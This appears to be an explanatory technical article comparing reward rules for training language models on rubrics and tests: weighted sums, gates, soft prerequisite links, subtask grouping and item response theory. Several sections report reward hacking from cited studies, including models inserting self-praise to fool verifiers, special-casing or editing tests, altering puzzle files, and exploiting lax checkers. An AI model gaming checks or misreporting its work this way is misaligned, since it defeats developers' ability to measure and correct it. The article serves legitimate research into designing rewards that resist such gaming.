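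Weak judges are another cause. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, all three panel judges rejected 39% of the criterion credits it had newly gained early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality declined less than half as much. Something similar may explain part of the loss that ProRubric didn't recover. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before weighted-sum training and on about 45% afterward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this cause separately by planting known biases in a judge.

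The verifiers' most common mistake, which made up 32.9% of the wrongly credited cases, was to pass a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one. ProRubric may be prone to the same mistake, since a group of eight criteria with one verdict is a long compound requirement. A developer could have the judge check each criterion separately and let a program combine the verdicts, but then the judge's mistakes on single criteria would cause many false failures.

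Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel of expensive judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank while the panel's scores were rising. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, although the training reward kept rising.

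### Claiming a perfect score

He et al. found that during all-or-nothing training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the verifier into passing replies it should have failed. Their verifier reads the full reply before answering every question in the rubric, so one confident remark can affect many verdicts.

They responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean reply without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete reply whose last sentence isn't cut off. Under all-or-nothing grading, a reply that fails either criterion gets no reward. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria plus these two, and self-praise in a reply causes the verifier to pass two requirements the reply missed. The self-praise raises a fractional reward by 0.2 and lowers it by 0.1 for failing the clean-reply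 criterion, a net gain of 0.1, whereas that same failure reduces an all-or-nothing reward to zero.

He et al. report that the two criteria solved the problem, but they support this only with examples. In one, a teacher asks for up five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the extra criteria explained after each joke how it met the requirements, then repeated the jokes in "revised" versions. The model trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. He et al. don't count how often either model praised itself or test whether a fractional reward would have led to less self-praise.

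### Special cases for the tests

A program can earn a full pass without solving the task if it recognizes a test and returns the expected answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed coding benchmarks so that a test contradicted the written instructions, to measure how often models cheat. A program that follows the instructions must fail such a test, so every full pass involves cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on real repositories, but only 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. On the repository set, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

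This was an evaluation of finished models, so it can't show which training reward led to the behavior, but it does illustrate the incentive to cheat. If one test in 20 is wrong, an honest program scores 0 under all-or-nothing grading and 0.95 under a pass-rate reward. Cheating then adds 1 point under the first rule and 0.05 under the second. GRPO can erase that difference. If 15 honest programs tie and one cheats, the cheating program gets an advantage of +3.87 under either rule. Partial credit reduces the incentive only if the group also contains much worse programs.

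In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a pass/fail test reward and a basic reward for format. The models could alter the files that defined the puzzle and the test. Two of eight models learned to pass without solving the puzzle, and the other six improved at the real task. More models learned to cheat if they had first imitated about 15,600 sample solutions, of which only 1.2% passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating 96% of the time. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, but this filter could not remove those that passed by cheating.

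A model can sometimes game both kinds of grading without altering the checker. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. The checker accepted any answer that labeled the given trains correctly, so some models just listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5-mini did this 84 times at its highest reasoning effort and never at its lowest. In a controlled training run, the trick became increasingly common with this checker, while a checker that first renamed the trains prevented it. Partial credit for each train wouldn't have helped, because a list of the right trains labels every train correctly.

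Special-casing also occurs under partial credit, where Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found programs that printed a fixed string. *X-Coder* (2026) used the share of tests passed as its reward. A manual check of 700 of the trained model's programs found 56 with memorized sample answers and four that returned a constant or a crude guess. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, so special-casing added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score.

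A model trained with an exploitable reward doesn't always learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared small models trained on Python problems with about three tests each to models trained on about 105 different tests per problem. With the original tests, many wrong programs earned the full reward, and in the main model about half of these false passes were real bugs. But false passes didn't become more common over 400 training steps, and the two versions of the main model ended within 0.2 points of each other on new problems. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models new ways to exploit the tests. Larger models and longer training could give different results.

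Adding tests does more to prevent gaming under all-or-nothing grading than under a pass-rate reward. With all-or-nothing grading, a wrong program loses its whole reward if it fails even one new test. With a pass-rate reward, it loses only that test's share, and its score may even rise if most of the new tests are easy.

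## Can all-or-nothing and partial credit be combined?

The two simplest combinations leave both rewards unchanged. A developer can average them, as in the AdvancedIF comparison, or train on partial credit first and switch to all-or-nothing grading later, as in the experiments on code. In the ibuprofen example, reply B meets four of the five requirements but omits the warning about bleeding, while reply C greets the patient and gives the warning but fails the other three. Neither combination ranks C above B. Partial credit gives them 0.8 and 0.4, and averaging halves both scores because both replies earn zero under all-or-nothing grading. To put C ahead, a rule has to treat the warning differently from the greeting.

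### Giving the warning more weight

The most common way to do this is a weighted sum, where $w_j$ is the weight of requirement *j* and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

With a weight of 4 on the warning and 1 on each of the other requirements, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.625. In the group of three replies, B's advantage falls from +0.27 to −0.98, so training now makes B less likely.

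The warning's weight must be greater than the number of minor requirements to guarantee that every reply with the warning outscores every reply without it. That means a weight above 4 when there are four minor requirements and above 29 when there are 29.

Gunjal and colleagues weight each criterion by its label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded as mistakes the answer avoids. If the warning is essential and everything else is optional, C beats B by 0.59 to 0.55. But a reasonable person could also label the plain-language criterion important, and then B wins by 0.62 to 0.50.

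They also tried a method they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the reply together with the whole rubric and its labels, weighs the criteria itself, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. They describe fixed weights as potentially brittle but easier to interpret. Their largest reported gain, 31% on HealthBench, is relative to a judge with no rubric, not to the weighted sum.

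A single overall score also requires far fewer judgments. The paper's rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria and each prompt gets 16 answers, so judging every criterion separately takes 112 to 320 judgments per prompt, while implicit aggregation takes 16. However, the developer can't check how much the warning counted toward the score, and a judge biased toward polished writing could still give B a 7 and C a 5.

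More elaborate weights may not be worth the effort. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge chose for each task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights across the three models, and usefulness scores differed by at most one point.

### Why equal weights can count unequally

A weight has its intended effect only if the judge can tell whether a reply meets the requirement. Suppose a judge passes 95% of replies that meet a minor requirement and 5% of those that don't. Warnings are harder to assess, so it passes 80% of replies with an adequate warning and 40% of those without one. Even with a weight of 4 on the warning, B scores 0.68 on average and C scores 0.54. Meeting a minor requirement raises the chance of passing it by 90 percentage points, while giving the warning raises the chance of passing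 that requirement by only 40.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the reward gain of a criterion. If $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion *k* and $Y_k$ is 1 when the reply truly meets it, the gain is

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain. Fan and colleagues mostly study graded scores, which measure how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of about 9.3, so criteria with equal weights often had quite different effects on the reward.

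When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small errors in the total.

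Their own remedy limits extreme scores. For each group of rollouts, it pools the scores on all the criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. Any score outside the range between the two medians is replaced with the nearer median. This stops one very confident judgment from outweighing several ordinary ones. The share of correctly ordered groups rose to 77.2% and 16.1% on the same two datasets. Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, with three runs per method. The model's WritingBench score was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the limited ones.

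They also report that one benchmark's official importance weights are unreliable, because using them instead of equal weights lowered the share of correctly ordered groups in four of ten settings. But they define the correct order by the number of criteria each reply meets, so a weight that rightly put C ahead of B would count as an error. The test therefore can't show whether importance weights serve their purpose, though it does show that a developer should check the judge's accuracy on the most heavily weighted criteria first.

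### Making minor points depend on critical ones

A gate prevents minor points from making up for a critical failure. In the simplest version, the critical verdict multiplies the whole fraction:

$$R = c_5 \times \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5}{5}$$

B now scores 0 and C keeps its 0.4. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, which gives both replies zero, this rule gives C credit for the warning and lets it score higher by being shorter and clearer.

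Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics contain essential and additional criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A second gate gives zero to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

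The rule for partly met criteria can be harsher than it looks because the method first stretches the scores on each criterion to magnify small differences within a group. If every rollout scores above a threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.97 on two essential criteria, and the group's scores on both range from 0.90 to 0.98. Its stretched scores are about 0.94, so under the published formula it only partly meets both criteria and earns nothing. This can happen only with graded scores, such as the accuracy of transcribed text.

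Trained with the full method on each of three training sets, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. The gate's contribution to that gain is unknown because the full method also added rubrics, used programs to check some of the criteria, and stretched the scores, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the gate.

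Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of a gate more cleanly in their mathematics experiments with GDPO. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B quickly learned to write short answers, but fewer of them were correct. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

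They then made the easy reward depend on the hard one. If *e* is the easy reward, *h* the hard one and *t* a threshold, the new easy reward is

$$e' = e \times g, \quad \text{with } g = 1 \text{ when } h \ge t \text{ and } g = 0 \text{ when } h < t$$

Here, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME problems:

| Length reward | Method | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
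|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, GDPO produced a model that was more accurate than the untrained one and still much more concise. On the four other sets of problems, the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. It lowered GRPO's accuracy by about a point on three of them and left it the same on the fourth, so the condition isn't a reliable improvement by itself.

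The way GRPO rescales rewards within each group helps explain why the condition worked better than a smaller weight. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies within the group, and rescaling cancels any reduction in its weight, as with the small reward for Lua programs that merely ran. With the condition, every answer in that group earns zero, so nothing pushes the model towards short wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weight had a predictable effect once the condition was in place.

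A condition can also apply to just some of the requirements. If only the word limit depends on the warning, B still earns 0.6 for its greeting, plain language and offer of help. The conditional rewards for intermediate answers, described earlier, work similarly. *CARE* (2026) uses gates to guard against reward hacking. It multiplies the rubric score by the verdicts on a few criteria meant to catch it, so failing any one of them cancels the whole reward.

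### Partial gates for related criteria

Not every link between requirements is as strict as a gate. A clear explanation of the wrong treatment is worth less than a clear explanation of the right one, but a greeting is worth about the same in either case. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw these links for each rubric before training. The reward then reduces the credit for a criterion when the reply fails something the criterion depends on:

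$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply meets criterion *i*, and $q_i$ is the adjusted value that goes into the weighted sum. The product covers every criterion *j* on which *i* depends. $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for *i* that remains if the reply fails *j*. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if *i* applies only when *j* holds. An example of the last case is a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer, which should apply only to replies that give medical advice.

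Suppose the warning is a strong prerequisite for brevity, plain language and the offer of help, while the greeting doesn't depend on it. B gets 1 for the greeting, 0.2 for each of the other three and 0 for the warning, an average of 0.32. C still gets 0.4, which is higher. If the warning were only a weak prerequisite for those three, B would score 0.56, more than C. Someone has to decide how strong each prerequisite is, as they would with weights.

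A soft link also limits the harm when the judge is wrong. Suppose reply A is perfect, but the judge gives it only a 40% chance of containing the warning. If a hard gate removes all credit for the three dependent requirements, A scores 0.28, less than C. With soft links, A scores 0.59.

Lv and colleagues compared the rules with everything else held fixed, averaging over three training runs and three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law:

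| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on every link | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum with reworded criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft links | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than an ordinary weighted sum on every benchmark. This is the best evidence against using gates freely, but it is weaker evidence against a single gate on a carefully chosen requirement. The medical rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links, so one mistaken verdict could remove the credit for several good parts. Some of the links were also wrong; two people checked 180 of them and considered 91.7% valid.

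It is less clear why the soft links did so much better. Lv and colleagues argue that soft links keep credit that a hard gate throws away. However, when the judge decided that both a criterion and its prerequisite were met, soft links kept only 27% of the credit, not much more than the 19% for hard gates. In a smaller sample that people labelled, the figures were 65% and 23%, which fits the explanation better.

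The third row of the table shows a much simpler alternative, which keeps the weighted sum but writes the condition into each criterion, so that "uses plain language" becomes "gives the warning in plain language". Rewording the same three requirements this way leaves B with credit only for its greeting, so it scores 0.2, while C still scores 0.4. Rewording produced a little more than half the gain that soft links did.

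None of these versions helps if the rubric omits an important criterion. The links can only reduce credit, so they also can't represent alternatives, such as accepting a reply that either gives a dose or refers the patient to a pharmacist.

### Subtasks in programming contests

Programming contests have long combined the two kinds of grading by requiring perfection within a group of tests and adding up points across groups. The official 2026 rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics, or IOI, divide each task into subtasks worth 100 points in total. A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in it. If $s_j$ is the share of full credit earned on test *j* and subtask *k* is worth $P_k$ points, one program earns

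$$P_1 \min_{j \in 1} s_j + P_2 \min_{j \in 2} s_j + \dots + P_K \min_{j \in K} s_j$$

The Baltic Olympiad in Informatics uses the same idea. Under its 2026 rules, a program solves a subtask only by passing every test in it.

The groups make sense because a subtask usually limits the input, for example to small grids, so solving it means that a method works for a whole class of inputs. The brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests on the grid problem was too slow for large grids. If the subtask with small grids were worth 20 points, that program would earn 0.2 instead of 0.84. But the more promising program with a small logical error would earn nothing if the error caused one failure in every subtask, so it would still rank below the brute-force one.

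*MiMo* borrowed this scheme for training but grouped tests by measured pass rate. Equally difficult tests may check unrelated things, so passing a whole group doesn't necessarily mean the program handles a particular class of inputs.

Contests also combine submissions in a way that a training reward can't copy directly. The IOI keeps a contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions. In the example from its rules, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, so the contestant gets 70. As separate rollouts in a GRPO group, the two programs would earn 40 each, and neither would have an advantage over the other.

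Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used subtask scores after training instead. During reinforcement learning, a program earned a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, and the model's score on IOI 2025 problems rose only from 46.7% to 48.5%. Ficek and colleagues suspect that the sparse reward and the very long outputs limited the gain. During the test, the model submitted ten programs at a time, saw the best score so far on each subtask, and tried again. Over five rounds, its average rose from 361 to 468 points out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

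On problems from the ICPC, a contest with only pass/fail feedback, the same procedure raised the number solved from 8.6 to 9.4 out of 12 and leveled off sooner. A larger model from the same project later scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. Partial credit can therefore inform the next attempt even when it isn't the training reward.

Written replies can also be graded in groups, as ProRubric does with medical criteria, but the scores depend on which requirements are grouped together. Suppose the warning is one group worth 0.6 and the other four requirements form a second group worth 0.4. B then earns 0.4 and C earns 0.6. If the designer moves plain language into the warning's group because patients have to understand the warning, C fails both groups and earns nothing, while B still earns 0.4.

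### Rewarding what the verdicts reveal

Exam designers have another way to combine answers. They treat each question as evidence about one underlying ability, and some questions provide better evidence than others. Yazdani and colleagues apply this approach, called item response theory, to rubrics. Their model assumes that a reply has a single hidden quality *z* and that its chance of meeting criterion *j* is

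$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a reply has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ controls how sharply that chance rises around that point. A small network, updated throughout training, estimates both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits the pattern of passes and failures, assuming quality follows a bell curve.

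This can give different rewards to replies that an ordinary sum would score equally, such as two replies that each meet three requirements when one meets harder ones. All else equal, meeting an additional requirement always raises the reward.

The method rewards evidence of quality and ignores how important each requirement is. Suppose the warning has a difficulty of 1, the other four requirements have a difficulty of −1, every discrimination is 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The rewards are then about 1.01 for A, 0.32 for B and −0.60 for C. B scores higher than C because four passes are good evidence of a generally competent writer. A very high discrimination on the warning could put C ahead of B, but the calculation would still not include the risk to the patient.

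With Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting model met 1.7 percentage points more of the rubric criteria on average than one trained on the weighted sum. The gain was largest on difficult medical and scientific criteria, at up to 5.6 points. With two other models, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. Each result comes from a single training run.

A stronger reason to use the method is that it reduces judging. The model estimates how informative each unjudged criterion would be, and these estimates can be used to choose which ones to check. With only half of the criteria judged, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them judged. On the medical and science data, this cut the time per training step by about a quarter.

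The main weakness is assuming that each reply has a single quality. This assumption fails when two requirements compete. For example, a proper warning might push a reply over its word limit, and the failed limit would then count as evidence that the reply is poor. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with such trade-offs may need several qualities instead of one.

### What each rule costs

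The rules differ most when the critical requirement is rare. Suppose the model meets each minor requirement 90% of the time but gives the warning only 5% of the time, independently of the rest. The fourth column of this table shows how often all 16 replies in a group would get the same reward, and so teach the model nothing:

| Rule | B | C | Groups with identical rewards | Judgments per reply | What the designer must supply |
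|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 0.80 | 0.40 | under 0.1% | 5 | The requirements |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 59% | 1 to 5 | The requirements |
| Weight of 4 on the warning | 0.50 | 0.625 | under 0.1% | 5 | A weight for each requirement |
| Gate on the warning | 0 | 0.40 | 44% | 1 to 5 | A choice of critical requirements |
| Soft links | 0.32 | 0.40 | under 0.1% | 5 | The links and their strengths |
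| Two groups (60 and 40 points) | 0.40 | 0.60 | under 0.1% | 2 to 5 | The groups and their points |
| Item response theory | 0.32 | −0.60 | under 0.1% | 5 | A network that estimates difficulty |

The row for item response theory assumes that the judge checks all five requirements. Checking only three would require fewer judgments, but 0.6% to 1.5% of groups would get identical rewards, depending on which three are checked.

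A gate on a rare requirement leaves almost as many groups without a signal as an all-or-nothing reward does. If the model gives the warning 30% of the time instead, only 0.3% of groups contain no warning. But adding more gates brings the problem back. If the model passes each gate 30% of the time, independently of the others, every reply earns zero in 22% of groups with two gates and in 65% with three.

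Gates are safer than an all-or-nothing reward when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct parts, a single gate gives zero to 5% of perfect replies, compared with 23% under the all-or-nothing reward. A gate can also reduce the number of judgments, because the grader can check the warning first and skip the other requirements if it is missing. When only 5% of replies contain the warning, the grader makes an average of 1.2 judgments per reply.

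If a gate is softened, a group in which no reply has the warning can still produce an update, but that update is the same as with no gate at all. Suppose a missing warning multiplies the score by 0.2 instead of zero. When every reply in the group lacks the warning, all the rewards shrink by the same factor, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The update then favors the most polished reply, even though it leaves out the warning.
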